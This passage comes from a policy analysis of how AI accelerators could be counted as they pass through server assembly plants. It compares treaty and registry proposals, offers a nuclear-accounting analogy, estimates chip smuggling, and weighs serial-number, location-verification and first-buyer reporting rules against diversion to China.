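NVIDIA has powers that BIS lacks. It can stop supplying a company without charging it with anything, and its contracts apply in countries where American inspectors need permission to visit. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the American investigation had produced no public charges by December 2026. NVIDIA also has the serial number of every GPU board it has sold, and owners need its help with repairs and software.

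The threat to cut off supply works best against small assemblers, because a company with 1% of the market depends on NVIDIA far more than NVIDIA depends on it. Foxconn builds nearly half of the Blackwell racks, so NVIDIA couldn't cut it off without delaying its own sales for months. NVIDIA could probably still get counts from Foxconn, because the two companies have to agree on quantities to pay each other. A request for better records is also much easier to accept than a loss of business.

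NVIDIA's interest in sales is the usual objection to relying on its checks, and a valid one, but it is weaker when GPUs are scarce. If NVIDIA can sell everything it makes, it loses little by refusing a questionable buyer, because another buyer will take the servers. It also doesn't usually collect the premium that smugglers pay. Chen writes that Chinese buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent are willing to pay almost any price for AI servers, but in the Keelung case the alleged gain went to people along the resale route.

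If supply catches up with demand, each refusal becomes a lost sale, so checks cost more than they did in a shortage. Large customers are a problem even in a shortage. Megaspeed had received most of its Blackwells before or around the time Nvidia stopped selling to it. A manager may also want a sale that the company would be better off without, as the charges in Keelung suggest.

NVIDIA might also resist stricter tracking to avoid losing foreign customers. CSIS warns that they could turn to other suppliers if they think American chips send back information about them. CSIS also says that American chip designers neither openly opposed nor endorsed the Chip Security Act in 2025. Newsroom America, summarising a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, says NVIDIA privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the act, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. The industry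 still opposed the bill, which suggests that the main objection is commercial, at least for NVIDIA.

A monthly list from assemblers should raise fewer of these worries, because it adds nothing to the chip and collects nothing from the customer's data centre. Before releasing the next delivery of GPUs, NVIDIA could ask each assembler for the serial numbers of the GPUs it has received, shipped and still holds, and for the first buyer of each server. NVIDIA could start with the assemblers that sell to resellers, where the risk is higher and its leverage is greatest.

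## Where treaty and registry proposals place server assembly

A monthly list for NVIDIA would leave one company in charge of the count. Several researchers would instead have governments or an international agency keep it, mostly as part of an agreement to limit the training of dangerous AI systems. An agency enforcing such limits would have to know where nearly all accelerators are, including those in server factories. Yet most proposals mention the factories briefly or not at all.

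### Holders, suppliers and owners

The chain of custody that Shavit proposed in 2023 covers server assemblers without naming them. It makes "the most recent holder" responsible for missing chips, and that holder could be an assembler with 80,000 unsold GPUs. But Shavit's chip directory lists only final owners. To hold an assembler responsible, an inspector would have to prove that it received the chips, so the rule works only if somebody records each handover.

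In 2024 Sastry and colleagues listed an international AI chip registry among four ways to give governments a better view of AI development. They disagree about which of their suggestions, if any, are desirable, and warn that small design details could decide whether a measure helps or harms. For a registry, one such detail is whether a server plant counts as a holder of chips or only as a place they pass through on the way to a holder.

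Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge accelerators, adding in a parenthesis, "though they undergo further development before being shipped to data centers". Server assembly is presumably a large part of that further development. They propose that firms along the supply chain, which could include assemblers, document "the transfer and storage of components", and that data-centre operators register the chips they own. They say there are many ways to track chip production and "leave them to future work".

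*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two records. A global supply registry would collect production volumes and sales from "chip manufacturers, fabs, and semiconductor suppliers". A server maker isn't obviously any of these. A custody database would track finished chips by serial number and log their owners, their declared use and "any transfers across organizations or borders". An assembler that buys GPUs would appear in the database as an owner, but one that builds racks from a customer's GPUs would appear only if delivery to the factory counts as a transfer.

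*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that would avoid this problem by requiring reports of "possession, transfer, and decommissioning". An assembler possesses the GPUs on its shelves even if a cloud company owns them.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms, including a registry that would track each chip "from fabrication to deployment to destruction". Ansari thinks that such a registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and that governments could already use trade data to follow chips. The trade study Ansari cites uses customs codes 8542, which covers integrated circuits, and 8419. Neither code covers servers, which are normally classified under 8471. An analyst who followed only those two codes would lose track of a GPU once an assembler had put it in a server.

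*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Six would track chip production, seven would keep a registry of chip locations and three would inspect chip plants. The comparison has no category for inspecting server plants. Koopmanschap and Barten's own preferred regime would track every new accelerator "from fabrication through testing, packaging, and installation", a list that also omits server assembly.

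### What the draft treaty means by "assembly"

The most detailed text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would ban the development of artificial superintelligence and create an agency, the ISIA, to enforce the ban. The drafters say that they aren't experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

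Under Article VI, the agency would monitor the "production, sale, transfer, and installation" of new accelerators, including "testing, packaging, and assembly". Here "assembly" may not mean server assembly, because chip firms often use the word for putting a die into its package, and the treaty's definition of chip-making equipment uses "assemble" in much the same way. If Anyone Builds It is clearer in its online commentary on the article, which suggests monitoring memory production, chip fabrication and later steps such as "packaging, testing, server assembly". The drafters evidently want to include server plants, but the article leaves the final list to an annex that they haven't written.

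Article V may cover the plants anyway. It applies to any set of accelerators with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, and one of the drafters' examples is three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building. A server factory holds far more than that. A literal reading would make the factory a "covered chip cluster" even if every GPU were still in its box.

The country would then have to declare the factory and give the agency a register of its accelerators, with quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The first register would be due within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, with updates at least every 90 days. The country would also have to announce each planned transfer at least 14 days ahead, and the agency could send someone to watch. These reports would contain everything needed for a material balance, since the registers give opening and closing stock and the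 notices give receipts and shipments.

Some of these rules would be very awkward for a working factory. Morgan Stanley estimates that Foxconn built about 3,700 NVIDIA racks in April 2026, or more than 120 a day. Someone would have to announce each rack two weeks before it left the factory, perhaps before it had passed its tests. Under the rules, countries should also avoid keeping accelerators alongside unrelated computer hardware, but many assemblers build ordinary servers too. The agency would also continuously monitor what the accelerators were computing, which makes sense at a test station but not for boards on a shelf.

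Under one of the strict rules, a broken accelerator stays on the register as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction. This would help the count because a plant couldn't explain missing boards by saying it had scrapped them.

The drafters probably wrote Article V with data centres in mind. An annex could give factories different terms, such as a daily list of serial numbers received and shipped, with advance notice only for unusual transfers. A related plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters and relies on the concentrated chip supply chain to track new accelerators.

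### How the proposals compare

Four of the proposals contain enough detail to compare, though none has a separate set of rules for assemblers.

| Proposal | Who reports | Totals or serial numbers | How often | Who inspects | If the assembler's country hasn't joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Holders, then the final owner | A unique identifier per chip | When chips are resold or damaged | Governments, by sampling chips | No specific rule |
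| Scher and Thiergart | Supply-chain firms and data-centre operators | Unique identifiers | When chips are sold | International inspectors, by sampling | Shared export controls |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip makers and suppliers; later holders through the custody database | Totals in the registry, serial numbers in the database | At each transfer; totals close to real time | An international body, national regulators or certified auditors | Export controls and trade restrictions |
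| If Anyone Builds It | Member countries | Both | Every 90 days, and 14 days before a transfer | The ISIA | Normally no new accelerators |

All four proposals would identify individual chips, which could let an auditor catch a swap. But Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers won't withstand a determined adversary. They have in mind governments willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, a far larger effort than the alleged relabelling of Supermicro's replicas, which apparently required only stickers.

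Surprise visits are also harder to arrange than the table suggests. Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection of a suspected site needs a majority vote of the agency's council, and each country has to accept only 20 a year. The country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, which is long enough to change some labels but probably not to build thousands of fake servers. Officials may search vehicles leaving the site during that time.

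Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose a more modest plan in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which looks for measures that the United States could introduce in about a year. They explicitly include server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro in the chain of custody. They conclude that following the full paper trail of every chip "would simply not be feasible", so they propose that auditors trace a random sample from manufacturer to final facility.

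Much of the difficulty is legal. American officials can't easily get records from foreign companies, and liability is hard to establish after a resale. An agreement that obliged its members to open those records would remove much of the problem, but it wouldn't prevent forgery. The risk of forgery is one reason Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and that of on-site inspections as high.

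### The comparison with nuclear accounting

Several of these proposals use nuclear safeguards as a model. Ansari calls a chip registry "analogous to nuclear material accountancy", and Scher and Thiergart think governments would need to treat accelerators about as seriously as nuclear materials.

The material balance applies well to server assembly. A server plant can be a balance area, within which boards move freely between the tray line, the test station and the repair bench. The sender and the receiver would both report each transfer across the boundary. Staff would count the stock on a fixed date, with an inspector choosing some of the shelves.

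The nuclear system also has plants report to their own government, which reports to the IAEA. Server assemblers could do the same, and customs authorities would be an obvious place to start for bonded plants.

Nuclear inspectors already count separate, numbered objects, such as the fuel assemblies at a power reactor. A GPU board is much more like a fuel assembly than a drum of uranium powder.

The comparison with nuclear material fails when an item goes missing. Nuclear material emits radiation, and the IAEA can test samples from a suspected site for traces of the material, but a boxed GPU gives off no such signal. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen accelerators to be hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Inspectors are unlikely to make up for a gap in the accounts by searching for the missing chips, so the accounts need to be more complete.

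The number of chips is another problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million leading accelerators worldwide, and Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that any custody system would have to be automated because companies make millions more each year. Server plants that already scan serial numbers should be able to handle this volume, but it would be much harder for an agency that wanted to watch transfers in person.

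Private ownership adds the risk of leaking commercial secrets, which governments may find harder to manage than the volume. A list of Quanta's shipments would reveal how many GPUs each cloud company was buying, and when. Sastry and colleagues count leaks of sensitive commercial information among the main dangers of governing computing power. Nuclear companies have secrets too, but they seldom compete to install equipment as quickly as cloud companies do.

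It is also unclear how large a loss should cause alarm. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below the thousands of accelerators needed to train a frontier model, so one stolen server is not an emergency. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so small losses still matter if the chips end up in the same place. An agency would have to add up unexplained differences across plants and years, even if each was trivial on its own.

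### Assemblers outside the agreement

A country with server plants may refuse to join. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell accelerators to anyone in a non-member country, and production would stop at any facility the agency couldn't monitor. A plant outside the agreement would soon have nothing to assemble, so the agency wouldn't need its reports. The commentary by If Anyone Builds It presents access to chips as a reason for countries to join.

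Withholding GPUs should work better against assemblers than the penalties that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, such as cutting violators off from chip-design software and lithography machines. Server plants don't use that software or those machines, but they do need GPUs, and they can't get the leading ones elsewhere as long as members control fabrication and packaging.

The cut-off doesn't deal with GPUs already in the country. A plant that had 10,000 in stock when the treaty took effect could finish the servers and sell them to anyone its own government allows. NVIDIA's sales records would give members an upper limit on the plant's stock, but not the number left or the names of later buyers.

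Taiwan is the hardest case. Its factories package most of the leading accelerators, and the three largest rack builders are Taiwanese. But Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, and China claims it as Chinese territory. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States would lead the coalition together. A rule that denied accelerators to everyone outside a member state could exclude the companies that the agency most needed to count. The IAEA already inspects nuclear sites in Taiwan under a special arrangement, so a similar arrangement may be possible for chips.

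A plant in a non-member country could likewise accept inspectors and report its serial numbers in return for continued supplies. The draft treaty's presumption against such sales would need an exception, and the host government would have to let the inspectors in. It might well agree, since it would otherwise lose the plant.

### Stopping at the packaging line

The case for counting only at the early stages is that few companies control them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging, while three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. A small staff of inspectors could cover these sites, and governments could halt production there as a last resort. An early count also gives the same total wherever the servers are assembled. The agency could compare that total with the number of accelerators in declared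 data centres without asking assemblers for anything.

That comparison would show how many accelerators were in between, but not which company had them or whether a growing gap came from theft or a busy quarter.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures in which researchers traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million accelerators to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even with a good estimate of production, more than a fifth of the accelerators had no named owner. The researchers were using public information, so an agency with legal powers should do better, but assemblers' shipping lists would be among the first things it asked for.

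Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if all new chips go into monitored facilities, governments need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. This holds only if almost no chips disappear between packaging and installation. They accept that chips become easier to take in transit as the number needed for a violation falls, and the same should be true at a server plant.

Future security hardware may bring inspectors to the server plants anyway. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof enclosure around a GPU or a whole server, containing a second processor that checks what the GPU is doing. Workers could fit it to new equipment on its way to the data centre. The natural place to fit a server-sized enclosure is the factory that builds the server, and an inspector who certified the enclosure there could record the serial numbers at the same time.

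The early count is enough for an agreement that caps production. An agreement that every large group of accelerators will be monitored also needs some record of the stages in between, though that record needn't begin with a report on every GPU. The agency could pick serial numbers at random from the packaging firms' and NVIDIA's lists and ask assemblers to produce each GPU or say who received it. If 1% of the GPUs were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If 0.1% were missing, it would include at least one only about 26% of the time.

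## What is lost if server assemblers do not report

An agency that samples serial numbers could manage without routine reports from server assemblers. It would know how many accelerators the designers had shipped and how many the data centres had installed, but it would have to judge whether the difference was normal. The number that could go missing before the difference looked wrong depends on how long accelerators normally take to get from the designer to the data centre.

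### A model of the accelerators in between

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose designers ship 8 million accelerators a year, and each one takes 10 weeks to reach a data centre and start working. The number in between at any time is

8,000,000 × 10 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.54 million

If the agency overestimates the average delay by just one week, 154,000 accelerators could go missing unnoticed. For example, if it expects a delay of 10 weeks and the real delay is 9, a gap of 1.54 million accelerators looks normal even though 154,000 of them are gone.

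If assemblers do report their stock, the agency has counts accurate to within 1% for the seven of the 10 weeks that accelerators spend with them. It still has to estimate how many are in lorries, aircraft and receiving bays, where they spend the other three weeks.

| | Accelerators | Error | Could hide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assembler reports: all 10 weeks | 1,538,000 | 10% | 154,000 |
| With reports: 7 weeks at assemblers | 1,077,000 | 1% | 11,000 |
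| With reports: 3 weeks in transit | 462,000 | 10% | 46,000 |

If server assemblers report, at most 57,000 accelerators could be missing unnoticed, compared with about 154,000 if they don't. Most of the remaining error comes from transit. Shortening the unmeasured transit time by a week would reduce the error by about 15,000 accelerators, while improving the assemblers' accuracy from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it by less than 10,000. Even if the assemblers' counts were off by 5%, the counting and transit errors would add up to 100,000, still well below the 154,000 without reports.

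The 154,000 is a limit on the total number of accelerators that could be missing, not on each year's losses. Stolen accelerators never reach a declared data centre, so the gap grows with each theft, and a thief who took 50,000 a year would exceed the limit in the fourth year. This assumes that data centres report exactly the accelerators they have.

### Current production figures

Eight million a year is close to NVIDIA's output alone. At Morgan Stanley's estimated rate for April 2026, NVIDIA's racks account for about 7.2 million GPUs a year. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025* (2025) reports a J.P. Morgan forecast of 7.5 million for 2026. That forecast had the mix wrong, since it put Rubin at three quarters of the total, while TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) projected that Blackwell would account for 71% of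 NVIDIA's high-end shipments.

Figures for the other designers are less complete. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts shipments of Google's TPUs at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. For Amazon and AMD, Epoch AI has published 2025 estimates by chip and quarter. Amazon's figure below is lower than the January 2026 estimate because Epoch AI cut its total for Trainium2 chips in March from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. The calculation applies that cut evenly to every quarter.

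| Designer | Accelerators per quarter | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| NVIDIA (racks only) | 1.8 million | At the April 2026 rate |
| Google | 0.8 million | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon | 0.3 million | Third quarter of 2025 |
| AMD | 0.1 million | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Total | 3.0 million | |

That is 12 million a year, which is probably too low because it leaves out NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers and any growth at Amazon and AMD. NVIDIA's revenue provides a rough check. Epoch AI's figures total about 1.03 million NVIDIA GPUs for the third quarter of 2025, and NVIDIA reported 110% higher data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier. At constant prices, that would mean nearly 2.2 million GPUs in that quarter. Prices have risen, so 1.8 million is plausible.

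Server counts are less helpful because the number of accelerators per server varies. TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) forecasts that almost 2.8 million AI servers will ship in 2026. Those servers would hold about 11 million accelerators at four per server, or 22 million at eight.

At 12 million accelerators a year, every result in the model grows by half. Without assembler reports, about 2.3 million accelerators are between the stages that do report, and a 10% error could hide 231,000 of them. With assembler reports, the two errors are about 16,000 and 69,000.

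### How well an agency could guess

The 10-week delay is the weakest input. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install. It says installation takes more time but doesn't estimate how much. The delay probably also varies a lot between buyers, since some have a data hall ready while others are still waiting for a power connection.

Growth makes it harder to guess how many accelerators will normally have left the designers but not yet been installed in data centres. NVIDIA's revenue rose 20% in a single quarter. If the number of accelerators rose as fast, this normal quantity would soon increase by about 300,000 in the 8-million model. An agency with the designers' shipping figures could allow for that increase, but it couldn't easily tell whether data centres were also taking longer to install what they received.

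The model starts counting when the designer ships the accelerator, but a count could also start at the packaging line, as some of the treaty proposals suggest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. That is four and a half weeks of production in the 8-million model, so an agency counting from the packaging line would also need NVIDIA's stock figures.

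Estimates made without any reports are off by more than the model's 10%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures reports an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15% below NVIDIA's own figure of 3 million, and attributes the difference to possible errors in prices and product mix. Epoch AI is more confident about NVIDIA than about any other designer. For most chips, the upper end of its range is about twice the lower end.

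### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

The known cases give some idea of how many accelerators an agency would be looking for. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's. It corresponds to 466,000 physical chips, because many of the smuggled chips were more powerful than an H100.

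The researchers estimated the same quantity in two ways. One estimate used cases of diversion, in which chips left the legal supply chain. The researchers collected the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and increased it to allow for undiscovered cases. They did this by simulation, drawing thousands of random values for each uncertain input and recording the spread of results.

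The other estimate starts from resale in China. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold, then added chips that Chinese companies had obtained without a broker. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, most handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This estimate builds on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), which estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, so the similarity of the two groups' results is weaker support than it looks.

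The diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale estimate has a median of 700,000. Epoch AI combined them by averaging the simulated values, with more weight on diversion. The combined range is narrower than that of either estimate, and may be too narrow because five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence.

A rough calculation comes close to the diversion estimate. The case table lists 141,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 111,000 for Megaspeed and about 30,000 for everyone else. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed ones. The midpoints are 75% and 50%, and about 80% of the reporting is supposed to be accurate:

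(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The total is about 610,000 if investigators and journalists detect 25% of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they detect 10%, and 190,000 if they detect 80%. The last two totals are very close to the ends of Epoch AI's range for diversion, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips, and Epoch AI based its 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

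### Buyers and factories

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in the case table. The figures for both cases are partly allegations. Only one of the three defendants in the Supermicro case has pleaded guilty, and Megaspeed faces no public charges. The other ten entries range from six chips to about 10,000.

None of the twelve entries describes a theft from a server factory. Epoch AI notes that the known diversions all went through middlemen, and Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same pattern, with front companies buying the chips legally from American suppliers and brokers in Southeast Asia rerouting them.

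Some thefts from factories may have gone unreported, since prosecutors and journalists have mostly looked for export fraud. But a factory has its own reasons to look for stolen GPUs, while a seller has already been paid for any GPUs its customer diverts.

This limits what assembler reports could have achieved in the known cases. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 diverted chips is about three times the error in the 8-million model. Even without assembler reports, diversion on that scale should have produced a visible gap if the buyers had told the truth. But Company-1, where inspectors allegedly found replicas of the Supermicro servers, would presumably have registered the real ones as its own, which would have closed the gap in the records.

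### If designers and data centres report serial numbers

The case against making assemblers report is stronger with serial numbers than with totals. NVIDIA could file the serial number of every GPU it sells, and data centres could file the serial number of every GPU they install. Any GPU that appeared on NVIDIA's list but never on a data centre's would be missing, and the agency could identify it without a report from the assembler.

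Without reports from server assemblers, the agency could still find missing GPUs by comparing NVIDIA's list with the data centres' lists, but it would take a long time. On any given day, 1.54 million GPUs would be on NVIDIA's list and not yet on a data centre's, nearly all of them for ordinary reasons, so the agency would have to wait until a GPU was unusually late. If one in 20 GPUs normally takes more than 20 weeks to appear on a data centre's list, flagging every GPU still missing after 20 weeks would flag 400,000 a year. That is far too many to investigate, so the agency might wait 26 weeks.

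If a pallet of GPUs left NVIDIA on 5 January and disappeared on the way to the assembler, the loss would not be flagged until 6 July, and by then the GPUs could have been sold several times. If the assembler filed a daily list of the GPUs it received, the loss would show up within about two weeks.

The agency would also lose a reliable record of who last had the GPU. NVIDIA could name the company it sold the GPU to, and that company could look up what it did with the GPU. This would often be enough if the company was honest and kept good records. But the company would be answering six months later, knowing which GPUs were under investigation, and an employee who had helped divert them would have had time to change the records. A list filed on the day of shipment is much harder to change afterwards.

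There would also be no record linking each GPU's number to its server's number. Invoices and customs papers usually describe servers, while NVIDIA's list describes GPU boards. NVIDIA can't supply the link for most machines because other companies assemble most of the servers that contain its GPUs, according to Epoch AI. If police in another country photographed the label on a server, the agency would have to find the assembler before it could work out which GPUs had been inside. A data centre could read both numbers from a running machine, but a diverted server never reaches the data centre that was supposed to report it.

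Shipping lists that an assembler keeps and produces on request would partly replace routine reports. They would be good enough for tracing a server found in China, but less useful than routine reports for detecting a loss quickly or exposing a dishonest employee.

### Identity and location checks on the chip

Checks over a network could replace some of the assembler's information once a chip is running. Recent accelerators support attestation, in which the chip signs a message with a secret key stored inside it. A valid signature proves which chip sent the message, and moving a sticker from one board to another doesn't change the key.

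The same function can establish roughly where the chip is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away and would need a round trip of at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can also cause one.

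*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, estimates that a software version of location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. IAPS expects it to work better with a central chip registry. Grunewald and Fist suggest that designers could add it to existing chips through a firmware update, with a rule requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips aren't in China.

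A boxed or switched-off chip can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald accept that the method reveals little during shipping and warehousing, which make up most of the period the model covers. They suggest starting with location checks, then doing a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong.

The agency also needs to know when a chip should start responding. Grunewald and Fist propose that buyers verify a chip's location within a month of its shipping date. If the shipping date is the day NVIDIA ships the chip to an assembler, nearly every chip in the model would miss the deadline. If it is the day the finished server leaves the assembler, a month is reasonable, since the server then has about three weeks to travel. The agency would have to get that date from the assembler, so although the location check is supposed to replace assembler reports, it works best with them.

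Assemblers could also collect evidence from the GPUs themselves. When they test a finished rack, its GPUs have power, often for the last time before they reach the data centre. A signed message from each GPU during the test would prove that it was running then, and its response time could show that it was near the factory. The assembler could attach these messages to its shipping list. They wouldn't show where the rack went next, but a clerk couldn't forge them by printing false paperwork.

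### Totals or serial numbers

Totals are easier to file than serial numbers and reveal less about customers, but discrepancies in them can cancel out. If one assembler is missing 500 GPUs and another counts 500 twice, the agency will find no difference when it adds the two reports. With serial numbers, it would find 500 GPUs missing from every list and 500 listed twice.

Small diversions can't be detected in totals. The 592 GPUs that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case would be about 1% of the 57,000-GPU error that remains even with assembler reports. A list of serial numbers avoids this problem because the agency looks up each GPU separately.

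An ordinary office computer could handle the data on eight million accelerators a year, which is about 22,000 a day. Secrecy is a better argument than data volume for reporting only totals. As a compromise, assemblers could file an encrypted list every day and give the agency the key only when it was looking for particular GPUs. The list would still be a record from before the investigation.

### Partial coverage

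Governments may decide they can't require every assembler to report, or can't require every kind of information. Three limited versions of the requirement would each lose something different.

| Rule | Theft from a plant | Server found in China | Unknown firm buying thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock totals from the three largest assemblers | Large thefts at those three | No help | Not visible |
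| Serial-number lists from all assemblers | Visible | Leads to the assembler | Not visible |
| First-buyer reports from all assemblers | Not visible | Helps if the report lists serial numbers | Visible |

Reports from Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron alone would preserve most of the counting accuracy. If they handle 86% of the 8 million accelerators, the same share as for NVIDIA's racks, the unmeasured stock at other assemblers would be about 151,000. A 10% error in estimating that stock would add about 15,000, raising the total error from 57,000 to about 71,000.

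But the sellers in the known cases were mostly companies like Supermicro and Aivres, which this rule would leave out. Buyers outside the biggest cloud companies also account for a growing share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts quarterly revenue from these buyers at $47.5 billion, or 44%, compared with $60.1 billion from the biggest cloud companies. The growth rates imply that their share was about 31% a year earlier. Outsiders know least about these buyers, and Epoch AI says in the *Methodology* for its chip ownership estimates that it has no comprehensive breakdown of them.

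Serial-number lists without buyers' names would help with thefts and tracing, but they would not have shown that Company-1 was buying far more servers than it could run.

First-buyer reports would have shown that, and they are probably the most useful of the three against the kind of diversion discovered so far. The named buyer may be a front company, but the agency would at least have an address to visit and a quantity to look for. The reports would not help detect a theft inside a plant unless they also included stock.

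Grunewald and Fist's proposed notification rule is a broader form of first-buyer report. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled items would have to report the transaction to the American export-control agency within a month if it involved a foreign place or company. Grunewald and Fist expect the burden to be small, because large sellers already track this information and small distributors could fill in the form by hand.

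Whether a delivery had to be reported would depend on how the rule defines an item. The rule refers to an export category that covers computers and their assemblies, so an item might be a whole server. In that case, none of the deliveries of the 130 servers in Keelung, which went out in batches of 2, 64 and 64, would have reached the threshold. If the rule counted GPUs instead, both batches of 64 would have required a report, because each contained 512 GPUs. EarthMade's order of 27 servers, with about 216 GPUs, would also reach the threshold only if the rule counted GPUs. Setting the threshold in GPUs would avoid this problem.

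### Moving to firms outside the rule

Diverters would have a strong reason to buy from assemblers that didn't report, and they already change suppliers easily. Most of the Chinese sellers whose interviews Grunewald and Fist reviewed worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad.

The more GPUs that non-reporting assemblers handle, the easier it is to divert some through them. Suppose a diverter wants 20,000 GPUs a year. If only the three largest assemblers report, the others handle about 1.1 million of the model's 8 million accelerators, and the diverter needs less than 2% of that 1.1 million. If only firms that handle fewer than 1,000 a year are exempt, the diverter needs more than 20 of them, and each would have to divert its entire supply. NVIDIA would notice these firms' growth if it looked, because they all have to get their GPUs from somewhere.

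Diverters could also keep the same assembler and change the buyer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had obtained advanced NVIDIA chips. Some of them later leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia. This doesn't prove smuggling, but an assembler would truthfully report an American first buyer, and an agency that checked only foreign buyers would overlook the sale.

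The November export rule may encourage this, since EconoTimes notes that it exempts many buyers with American headquarters. A reporting rule for assemblers should therefore cover domestic sales too. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so a rule limited to exports would miss the first sale of most accelerators.

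The agency could also make it harder for diverters to move to exempt assemblers. Each quarter, it could ask NVIDIA which exempt assemblers had bought much more than before, and require those firms to report from then on.
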